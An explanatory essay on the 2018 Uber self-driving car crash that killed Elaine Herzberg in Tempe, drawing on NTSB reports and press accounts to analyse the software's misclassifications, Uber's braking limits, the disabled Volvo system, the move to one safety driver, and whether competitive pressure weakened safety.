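# How competition and commercial pressure weaken safety when AI is deployed, with the 2018 Uber self-driving crash as the main case

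## The crash, the technology and the question

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often decide for themselves when a system is ready for use. Waiting costs money, and a competitor may get there first, so a company can have strong reasons to go ahead that are unrelated to safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that such companies often race to bring the first product to market rather than the safest. The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona, the first involving a self-driving car, is one of the best documented cases for testing that argument.

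At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a computer-driven Volvo XC90 struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The ride-hailing company Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, which uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake without a human. One safety driver, a person paid to watch the car and take over when it fails, sat at the wheel. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but it never classified her as a pedestrian, and the car made no emergency stop.

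The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out these facts in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. It named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers, both of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. They also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. None of the findings mentions rivals, investors or deadlines.

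Other accounts are simpler. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says the car failed to brake because Uber had disabled emergency braking. An opinion piece in Gizmodo places the crash in an industry where the need to be first took priority over safety. Together, these accounts form the popular version, in which Uber switched off the brakes to beat its competitors. Judging that version requires knowing roughly how such a car works and why its builders might limit its braking for reasons unrelated to competition.

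### How a self-driving test car works

Uber's system drove only on routes the company had mapped in advance. According to the NTSB, the car carried one lidar unit, which measures distance with laser pulses, along with eight radars and eleven cameras. The software used their data to continually build a picture of the surroundings and classify each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other".

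The software next used an object's class to predict its path. It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as standing still. It then compared the predicted paths with the car's own route and adjusted the motion plan (the intended speed and steering) wherever the two crossed. A wrong label therefore led to a wrong predicted path, which could keep the car from slowing down when it needed to.

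Most adjustments were gentle. The software treated a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about seven-tenths of the acceleration of gravity, or applying the brakes very abruptly. A design rule called action suppression then delayed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard again or the safety driver took over. A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres every second and needs about 29 metres to stop at that rate of braking, so a one-second delay lengthens the stopping distance by more than two-thirds.

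Software under development will make mistakes, and the NTSB regarded this as normal for any new technology. Self-driving cars differ in that developers test them among people who never agreed to take part. Testing them therefore requires several safety layers, which are independent safeguards that can each prevent or soften an accident if the others fail. If the software misses one dangerous situation in 100 and the safety driver independently misses one in 100, both will miss the same situation only once in 10,000.

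The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that the failures are independent. The more reliable a machine is, the less closely people watch it, an effect that researchers call automation complacency. The safety driver in Tempe was looking at the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time that the car was moving. If a driver misses one situation in three, the combined figure worsens from one in 10,000 to one in 300. Developers can add a second person in the car, a camera that checks where the driver is looking, or automatic emergency braking, the factory-fitted system that brakes when a collision is imminent, but none of these is perfect either. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022), a reanalysis of the crash, starts from the premise that every defence has weaknesses and that disasters happen when several defences fail together.

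### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software reports a hazard that doesn't exist and can make the car brake hard for no reason. Every driver, human or computer, faces some version of this problem, and a car that stopped for every possible hazard would be useless. Brad Templeton (2018), in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, gives the example of a cloud of lidar points about five feet high, which might be swirling leaves or a person.

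In the simplest design, the software scores how dangerous each suspicious object is, and the car brakes when the score passes a threshold the engineers chose. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a test fleet that meets 1,000 suspicious objects in a month. Ten are real hazards, and the other 990 are leaves, shadows or parked cars.

| Braking threshold | Real hazards caught | Real hazards missed | Needless stops |
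|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 99 |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| High | 7 | 3 | 5 |

At the low threshold, the software correctly ignores nine in ten harmless objects, but 99 of its 109 stops are still needless because harmless objects are so much more common than dangerous ones. Raising the threshold to the top setting eliminates 94 needless stops, but the software then misses three real hazards. To reduce both needless stops and missed hazards, the engineers need software that distinguishes people from leaves more reliably, which takes time to develop.

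Measurements on recent braking systems show the same pattern. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system that, when set to a low threshold, caught 99.4 percent of real obstacles. However, a third of the objects it confirmed as obstacles were not obstacles, and in evening light that share rose to nearly three-quarters. Higher thresholds reduced false confirmations but missed more obstacles. In simulated driving, *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports a sensitive setting that braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions. It also braked in 29 of 46 runs where nothing was wrong, mostly because of cars parked along the kerb. By contrast, *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake for objects crossing the car's path.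 In simulation it braked needlessly in only about 1 percent of harmless trials, but it failed to brake in about a quarter of the collisions that braking could have avoided.

Needless stops are also dangerous. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the international standard ISO 21448 treats unintended braking as a hazard because following cars may hit the vehicle from behind and passengers may fall. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count does not show how many of those 25 involved a needless stop.

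So a firm may limit automatic braking to avoid rear-end collisions, to give passengers a smoother ride or to make a demonstration look good, and the software could be the same in each case. Several of these motives appear in Uber's internal documents. In November 2018 Business Insider published an investigation based on internal emails and accounts from seven current and former employees. It described a document that the product team had sent a year earlier, which allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days after that document was sent, several engineers announced that they were suppressing emergency manoeuvres for safety reasons. They said a sudden manoeuvre could cause an accident if the safety driver did not take over and other motorists were not paying attention.

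Whether a high threshold for braking is reckless depends on the other safeguards in place. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing hard braking may be technically reasonable, but it objected to Uber's combining this with software that did not brake at full strength merely to soften an unavoidable crash. Templeton similarly says that a team could get away with such tuning if its safety drivers were good.

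### External costs, races and three kinds of pressure

Herzberg was not Uber's customer or employee. Harm that a firm causes to others is an external cost, and the firm has less reason to prevent it. Say a precaution costs $1 million and prevents expected harm of $3 million, of which the firm would bear only $500,000 through damages and lost business. A firm that looks only at its own accounts will skip the precaution even if it has no competitors, although society as a whole would be $2 million better off with it.

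Competition adds a different problem, because a company may be willing to pay for a precaution but unwilling to lose six months to a rival that skips it. If every company reasons this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its standards because the others do and all end up with less safety than they would prefer. Hendrycks and colleagues think this can happen even to firms that want to take care, since rigorous procedures slow them down. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* predicts that self-driving companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly unless regulation and clear standards stop them. Both arguments are based on incentives, and formal models describe more exactly the conditions under which the race occurs.

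How seriously a company treats risk depends largely on its safety culture, meaning its shared values, habits and procedures. Pressure can weaken that culture, but inexperience can also leave it weak from the start. Uber's self-driving unit had given the duties of safety manager to its head of operations, who had no background in safety management. Uber may have been acting in haste, or, as a software company, it may not yet have known what expertise it lacked.

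A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. The nearest equivalent for a self-driving car would be a fixed set of track tests that new software must pass before it goes on the road. Macrae notes that Uber did not have one.

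People who say that "competition" caused a safety failure often mean one of three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Competition with rivals is the most familiar pressure. In August 2016 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said that if another company was first to offer a cheaper or better service, "Uber is no longer a thing". Business Insider's *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars* includes the remark, and many later accounts of the crash repeat it. It is good evidence of how Kalanick saw the market, but weaker evidence about the decisions of late 2017, because he was no longer chief executive by then.

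Pressure for revenue comes from investors and customers. Sources told Business Insider that Uber's self-driving unit was spending $600 million a year, and according to press reports cited by Macrae, Uber planned to launch a driverless taxi service at the end of 2018. Passengers will not pay for a ride that makes them sick. A company with no competitors would face the same pressures if its shareholders were impatient.

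Pressure can also come from inside the firm, when people want to please a boss or earn a bonus. Business Insider's sources said the unit's leaders feared that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. Some also described bonuses for hitting milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since abolished them. Most of this account comes from current and former employees whom the article does not name, all of whom described the unit's culture as toxic.

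Macrae groups Kalanick's remark, the fear of closure and the wish to impress Khosrowshahi under one heading, "existential pressure". The three are connected, since the fear of closure arose partly because the unit seemed far behind its competitors, and rivalry may therefore have reached the engineers through their managers' worries. But the remedies differ. A better bonus scheme would not reassure a company that expects to lose its market. An agreement among companies to slow down might, but it would do little about a badly designed bonus. Macrae's study also does not independently confirm the insiders' account, because it draws on the same press reporting on this point.

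### What would show that pressure lowered safety

Commercial pressure can also favor caution. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there. When tests resumed in December 2018, the cars kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Managers who had foreseen this would have had strong commercial reasons to go slower. The question is therefore when commercial pressure lowers safety, and what evidence would show that it did in a given case.

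Theory suggests looking for weakened safety where being early is worth a great deal, most of the harm would fall on outsiders, the danger is hard to see beforehand, and nobody outside the firm checks its work. It is harder to show that pressure weakened safety in a particular case. The evidence must show that a safeguard was weaker than before, or weaker than the firm's own staff thought necessary, and that the pressure came before the change and reached the people who made it. It should also show their reasons, preferably in documents written before the accident, because people who left the company on bad terms and people who still work there both have motives to slant their accounts afterwards. The most useful evidence is a comparison with similar firms, or with the same firm at another time, that kept the safeguard when the pressure was lower.

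Innocent explanations should also be considered. Two pieces of equipment may interfere with each other, or engineers may honestly misjudge a risk. The two emails of November 2017 show why the motive is hard to determine. Their order is consistent with Uber restraining its brakes because it wanted a smooth demonstration, but the engineers' written reason supports a different explanation.

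## What the Uber car's software did in the last six seconds

Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg early enough for the car to stop gently, but it kept mispredicting where she was going, so for most of the last six seconds it did not predict a collision. Uber's limits on hard braking therefore had no effect until 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from data the car recorded, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip.

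### From detection to impact

The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away. She was walking from left to right, about 3 metres out from the median. This table condenses the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
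| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

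The software changed its label for Herzberg five times, not counting several quick switches between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, and never labelled her a pedestrian. At 3.9 seconds, she had just stepped into the lane to the left of the car's. The software had labelled her a vehicle, so it predicted that she would continue along that lane, which did not require the car to slow down. The car lost some speed before the collision, but at first only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

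The changes of label also disrupted the software's tracking of Herzberg. *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, a post on Brad Templeton's blog, compares a self-driving car's view of the world to the frames of a film. To calculate an obstacle's speed and direction, the software has to recognize it as the same thing that appeared slightly to one side a tenth of a second earlier. Uber's software ignored the earlier positions each time the label changed, as if Herzberg had just appeared.

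Software that used those positions to extend Herzberg's path in a straight line could have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead, whatever label it gave her. By a rough estimate from the NTSB's measurements, she covered 3 metres between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, a speed of 1.8 metres per second. She had just entered a lane 4.1 metres wide. At that speed she would cross it in about 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before the car arrived, which is close to what happened.

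Anonymous commenters disagreed about this under another post on Templeton's blog, *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*. One thought that tracking her without any label would have left plenty of time to brake. Another objected that software has trouble linking successive views of an object it cannot recognise, especially a bicycle seen from the side. Uber's later software kept an object's history when its label changed, which suggests that the problem could be overcome.

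Uber had also not designed the software to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk. The software assigned a likely goal to vehicles and bicycles, but not to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, as long as it continuously labelled them a pedestrian and measured their speed. Herzberg's case never met these conditions. Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. Safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it.

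At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software labelled Herzberg a stationary "other" object partly in the car's lane. It planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three-tenths of a second later, it labelled her a bicycle again and predicted that she would be directly in the car's path. It could no longer steer around her, so it registered an emergency and began one second of action suppression.

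When that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and the software planned a gradual slowdown. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Because of a communication delay, the data do not show whether the slowdown had begun by then. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

Accounts of the crash disagree about these times, partly because the investigators revised them. In the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, the software first detected Herzberg about 6 seconds before impact and identified an emergency at 1.3 seconds. The final figures are 5.6 and 1.2. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the system predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and began evasive action. In the final timeline, the software planned a path around Herzberg at 1.5 seconds,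 but the plan failed before the car could carry it out.

### The two systems behind "emergency braking was disabled"

Uber switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Uber also wrote rules that kept its software from braking hard in an emergency. The claim that Uber disabled emergency braking combines these two separate decisions.

Those rules depended on the two limits that marked an emergency. One was 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) for how hard the car braked, and the other was 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³) for how quickly the braking built up. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s².

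After the one-second action suppression, the software checked whether it could avoid the collision within those limits. If it could, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

Together, these rules made hard braking very unlikely in a real emergency. An emergency meant a collision that the car could not avoid within its limits. After the one-second delay, the car would be closer, so unless the obstacle had moved or the software had misjudged the danger, the collision would be even harder to avoid and the car would only slow down gently. Removing the delay alone would therefore have started the alert and the gentle slowdown a second earlier, but it would not have made the car brake hard for Herzberg.

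The design left hard braking to the safety driver, but the car did not alert her when action suppression began. In *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, one contributor suggested that the car should have sounded an alarm at once and braked mildly. Another defended a short delay for checking sudden hazards but thought it should last 0.1 to 0.3 seconds rather than a full second. That is long enough for the software to take a few more measurements but too short for a driver to take over. The two proposals therefore assume different purposes for the delay, giving the driver time to act and giving the software time to check the hazard, and Uber wanted it to serve both.

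Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two other reasons for switching off the factory system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module was also not able to prioritize one command over the other if Volvo's system and Uber's software both told it to brake. Volvo had given Uber the access to switch the factory system off automatically whenever Uber's software took control. The factory system came back on when a person drove.

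The decisions to disable Volvo's functions and to leave emergency braking off in Uber's software were easy to confuse from the start. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* said that Volvo's functions were disabled under computer control. A few paragraphs later, it gave Uber's explanation that emergency braking manoeuvres were also not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". On the day the report was published, a Bloomberg story carried in Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) gave this explanation, which concerned Uber's software, as the reason for disabling Volvo's system.

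Uber's software, which was running, produced the figure of about 1.3 seconds before impact. MIT Technology Review reported it as the point when Volvo's brake system, which was off, would have reacted. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* offers another explanation, that Uber disabled its software's emergency braking to minimise clashes with human intervention, whereas Uber and Volvo described a conflict between two automatic systems.

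A wish for a smoother ride could explain why Uber restrained its own software, but it does not explain the radar interference. Evidence about Uber's motive for one decision therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

### What harder or earlier braking would have done

The estimates below show roughly how much each rule mattered. They are based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline and are not findings of the investigation.

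When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Over the next second it slowed to 40.5 mph and covered about 18.7 metres. It covered another 3.6 metres in the last fifth of a second, so it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency.

If a car travelling at speed v₀ brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its final speed v is given by:

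v² = v₀² − 2ad

If the car had braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² from that moment, v² would have been 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3, or about 60, at impact. The car would have hit at about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph.

Uber's software could not apply the brakes that suddenly, however. If braking starts from zero and builds at a steady rate j, the speed and the distance covered after t seconds are:

v = v₀ − ½jt²

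d = v₀t − ⅙jt³

If its deceleration had increased at 5 m/s³, the car would have covered the 22.3 metres in 1.24 seconds and hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, before the braking reached 7 m/s².

Uber later raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s³. At that rate, braking would have reached 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds, while the car travelled 6.6 metres. If the car had then braked at a constant 7 m/s² over the remaining 15.7 metres, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

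The car could brake harder than Uber allowed. Tempe police calculated from the road surface and the vehicle's capabilities that it could slow at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 9.0 m/s². At that rate it would have needed 20.6 metres (v₀²/2a) to stop, slightly less than the distance available.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed | Energy compared with the actual impact |
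|---|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph (recorded) | 100% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | 79% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph | 35% |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph | 20% |
| 0.92 g at once | Car stops | 0% |

The last result is a physical limit rather than a realistic forecast. Real brakes take a moment to respond, and the car travelled almost 2 metres every tenth of a second. With a lag of 0.2 seconds, even braking at 0.92 g would have ended in an impact at about 14 mph. But the calculation also assumes that Herzberg stayed in the car's path. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car by almost half a second, and in that time she could have walked another 0.8 metres towards the far side of its lane.

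Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, made a similar estimate, which appears in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*. Using the preliminary figure of 1.3 seconds, he said the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph. That matches braking for exactly 1.3 seconds at 6.5 m/s², the emergency threshold in the preliminary report. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so it would have braked for more than 1.3 seconds before impact. Allowing for this lowers the impact speed to about 17 mph, in line with the table.

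During the one-second delay, the car covered almost 19 of the 22 metres it had left. Even if it had then braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 37 mph. But if Uber had removed the delay and allowed braking to make a crash less severe, while keeping its limit on how quickly the brakes came on, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. That limit, which popular accounts rarely mention, mattered about as much as the delay.

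Late recognition mattered more than either. If the software had predicted the collision about 2.3 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped within both of Uber's limits, and no emergency rule would have applied. At that point the software had labelled Herzberg a bicycle and predicted that she would ride along the next lane. A contributor to *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* similarly concluded that the braking rules made the impact worse but the failure to predict her path made it unavoidable. That order of importance seems right, but "unavoidable" is a little too strong, since full braking 1.2 seconds before impact might just have stopped the car in time.

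### Whether Volvo's system would have prevented the crash

Volvo's City Safety system warns the driver of a likely collision, then brakes if the driver does not respond. The version in the crashed car could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and could avoid or soften collisions with them at speeds up to 43 mph. Uber's car was travelling at 43 to 45 mph for most of the last six seconds, at or just above that limit.

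Volvo simulated the crash with its own warning and braking system switched on. Its engineers could not be sure exactly how Herzberg had moved, so they used the videos to create 20 variations of her walking speed and crossing angle. In each, she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated system detected her as a hazard from 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking with 1.4 seconds left. Even when the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

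This result is physically plausible. At 1.4 seconds the car had about 26 metres left, and full braking from that speed takes about 21 metres, which leaves roughly a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The three low-speed impacts also look optimistic, because the system's stated capacity was to reduce speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would leave a car that started at 43 mph still moving at 15 mph.

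A track test gives better evidence about real sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the crash towards a motorised dummy that was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme had tested a Volvo S90 saloon with the same generation of technology. That car avoided an adult pedestrian crossing its path when it was driven at up to 37 mph, somewhat slower than Uber's car was travelling.

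From this evidence, the NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. David Zuby, chief research officer of an insurers' group, went further in BloombergQuint's *Uber Death May Have Been Avoidable With Volvo's Technology*. He said the system would have prevented or mitigated the crash, though he called it only "possible" that Herzberg would have survived. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) also overstates the NTSB's conclusion, reporting that investigators found the system would likely have prevented the crash. The NTSB's own wording fits the evidence better, because the simulation and the tests all point the same way, but none of them reproduced the night of the crash with real sensors and Herzberg's exact movements.

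Volvo's warning might have helped even if its brakes had not. In the simulation it came 2.5 seconds before impact, while Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before. The safety driver was looking down, and an earlier sound could have made her look up in time to stop. The simulation did not include any reaction from her, so it may understate the value of the complete system.

### What Uber changed by December 2018

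When Uber resumed testing on public roads on 20 December 2018, it had changed most of the features that had contributed to the crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it relabeled the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Uber had also shortened action suppression to less than a second to test the effect, then removed it. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some of these changes before the crash.

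At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. The new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. Stopping from 45 mph within 88 metres requires braking at only about 2.3 m/s², a third of Uber's emergency threshold.

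Uber's test suggests that the original sensors had gathered enough information and that the old software had misused it. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general. Uber ran the test itself, its engineers had already had six months to study the crash, and the result does not show how the software would handle a situation they had not studied.

Uber also told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not led to more needless hard braking. But it had tested the change only at up to 25 mph, where a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph. Fewer situations call for hard braking at that speed, so the result does not show that Uber could have safely removed action suppression from its faster cars in March 2018.

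By December 2018, Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency, which ended the interference without making them less effective. It had also worked with Volvo on rules for which system took priority when both tried to brake. The incompatibility the companies described was therefore real, but they fixed it within nine months of the crash. It explains why Uber could not simply leave Volvo's system on in March 2018, but not why Uber tested on public roads before solving the problem. Uber may have judged the work too slow or costly, or may never have looked for a solution.

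The NTSB accepted that Uber had switched off the car's factory collision-avoidance system because of technical complexities, but criticized Uber for not replacing everything the system could do. The investigators found that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the factory system.

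## Which other safeguards Uber had removed, and why

With Volvo's braking system switched off and Uber's own software unlikely to brake hard in an emergency, the safety driver was the last protection against a collision. Uber had weakened that protection too, by removing the second person from its test cars about five months before the crash and by rarely checking whether the remaining person was watching the road. The evidence that Uber was in a hurry is stronger for the decision to use one person than for its decisions about braking.

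### From two people to one

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each of Uber's test cars. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and what Uber called an event tagger sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and noting anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking, and during September and October it gave both jobs to the safety driver. The driver in the Tempe crash had started her training as a tagger, and Uber made her a solo safety driver on 25 October.

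Uber told the NTSB that it made the change because the tablet had made tagging easy enough for one person to do while watching the road, and because using one person per car let the company run more cars. The NTSB agreed that tagging had become simpler but said the safety driver now had more to do overall, because she sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Uber limited entries while the car was moving to one or two touches, so most of these glances were probably short, but one engineer who spoke to Business Insider compared the work to looking at a phone 10 to 15 percent of the time.

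The tagger had also helped watch the road, although often looking at a laptop instead, and in the NTSB's view had reminded the driver of her duties. The reminder may have mattered more in this case, because a driver is unlikely to stream a television show with a colleague in the next seat.

Some employees had safety concerns about the change, according to New York Times reporting that Morris (2018) summarises in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*. In a statement he added to the NTSB's report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that testing had been going so well that Uber decided it no longer needed a dedicated observer. He called this decision complacency as well. But company documents that had already reached the press suggest that testing was going badly.

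It is also unclear whether Uber was short of drivers. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Brad Templeton argues that safety drivers are easy to hire and that the number of cars usually limits how much a team can test. If so, cutting to one person per car would mainly help a company that wanted more testing within weeks. The NTSB's staffing figures support his argument. At the time of the crash, Uber had 254 safety drivers and 40 cars in Tempe. If each driver worked five eight-hour shifts a week, Uber could have put two people in every car for almost 16 shifts a week, or more than two a day. Leave and training would lower that number, but the second seat was probably not empty in March 2018 because of a shortage of drivers.

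### Rules that Uber rarely enforced

Uber's rules made phone use at the wheel a critical infraction, for which the penalty was dismissal. A camera in each car recorded the driver, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber said its spot checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

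Uber knew before the crash, from these 18 cases, that some drivers used their phones. It had looked at too few recordings to establish how common this was, but the true number of cases was presumably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of the Tempe driver, who had a clean disciplinary record. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, which Uber based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured how closely she watched the road.

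Drug testing was similarly lax. Uber's policy required tests before hiring, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after an accident, but the company never tested this driver, even after the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene immediately. A police specialist examined her there and found no reason to test her, so the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor. But it treated the missing tests as evidence that Uber gave little weight to its own rules.

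Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations served as safety manager while also running the test programme. Nobody's main job was therefore to assess how removing the second person would affect safety in a car that already lacked Volvo's braking system. Each decision might have seemed tolerable alone if people assumed another safeguard would catch a mistake.

Uber had removed the second person from its test cars, but it had never had a safety division or, as far as the record shows, regular video checks. The absence of a safeguard is much harder to trace to commercial pressure than its removal. Someone has to decide to remove a safeguard, and usually has a reason, but one may be absent only because nobody thought of it.

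### Automation complacency and the time available

The NTSB cites studies of automation complacency in air traffic control and simulated industrial plants, and it had seen the same problem in the grounding of a passenger ship. People watch a reliable machine less closely, so the safety driver's job becomes harder as the software improves.

Uber's software was far from reliable, but its failures may still have encouraged complacency. Company figures in Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* show that the cars often needed help, but seldom to prevent a collision. On the night of the crash, the system had handed control back to the driver once, about 19 minutes before the collision, and had alerted her. A driver with this experience might come to expect that failures would be minor and would trigger an alert. She had completed the route 73 times. On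 her first loop that evening, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same section of Mill Avenue, and nothing happened.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The 4-second estimate starts from when the software first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. But the car was then coming out of a curve, where drivers rarely look beyond their own lane. The 2-second estimate starts from when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB seems to have subtracted from both times the 2.1 seconds it takes to stop from 44 mph under full braking.

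That method probably underestimates how long the driver had. A car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time, so the driver could have started braking later than the subtraction suggests. When the road straightened, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and needed about 21 metres to stop. At 44 mph, it would have covered the other 53 metres in about 2.7 seconds. The driver might not have needed to stop, since slowing would have given Herzberg more time to walk clear.

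### The probable cause and its critics

The NTSB's statement of probable cause is that the safety driver failed to monitor the road and the car's automation, and it attributes this failure to her looking at her own phone throughout the trip. It lists five contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its safety drivers
- Uber's lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing automation complacency
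- Herzberg's crossing of Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk while impaired
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The NTSB attributed all three of Uber's failures to its inadequate safety culture. It did not list the software's errors or the braking limits separately in the statement, but in its findings it criticised Uber for not managing the risks they created.

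Marc Green, a specialist in human factors, thinks the NTSB put the wrong party first in its list of causes. In *Death By Uber 4*, he writes that the board explained at length that people cannot stay alert in the situation Uber had created, then named the person in that situation as the cause. He suspects the board was following an old convention in transport safety, which treats the last event before an accident as the probable cause and earlier ones as contributing factors. But Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure also happened in the final seconds, so the convention does not explain why the driver alone comes first. Green also cites a 2009 study of 27 NTSB investigations, in 26 of which the board had named a person as the cause.

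Green is right that most readers will take "probable cause" to mean blame, but the NTSB has a partial defence. By regulation, its investigations do not assign fault or liability, so the term is not meant as a judgment of who was most to blame. None of its six recommendations, which went to Uber, government agencies and an association of state officials, asked safety drivers to pay more attention.

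Green goes further and argues that the outcome would have been the same if the driver had been watching the road. Herzberg was wearing dark clothes and crossing at an unlikely place, and he thinks many ordinary drivers would have hit her. He adds that people supervising an automated car react more slowly than people driving. He also rejects the police's measurement of how far away she was visible. An officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 194 metres, but the officer presumably knew that someone would be there. The test therefore shows that Herzberg could be seen, but doesn't show that an ordinary driver would have noticed her in time.

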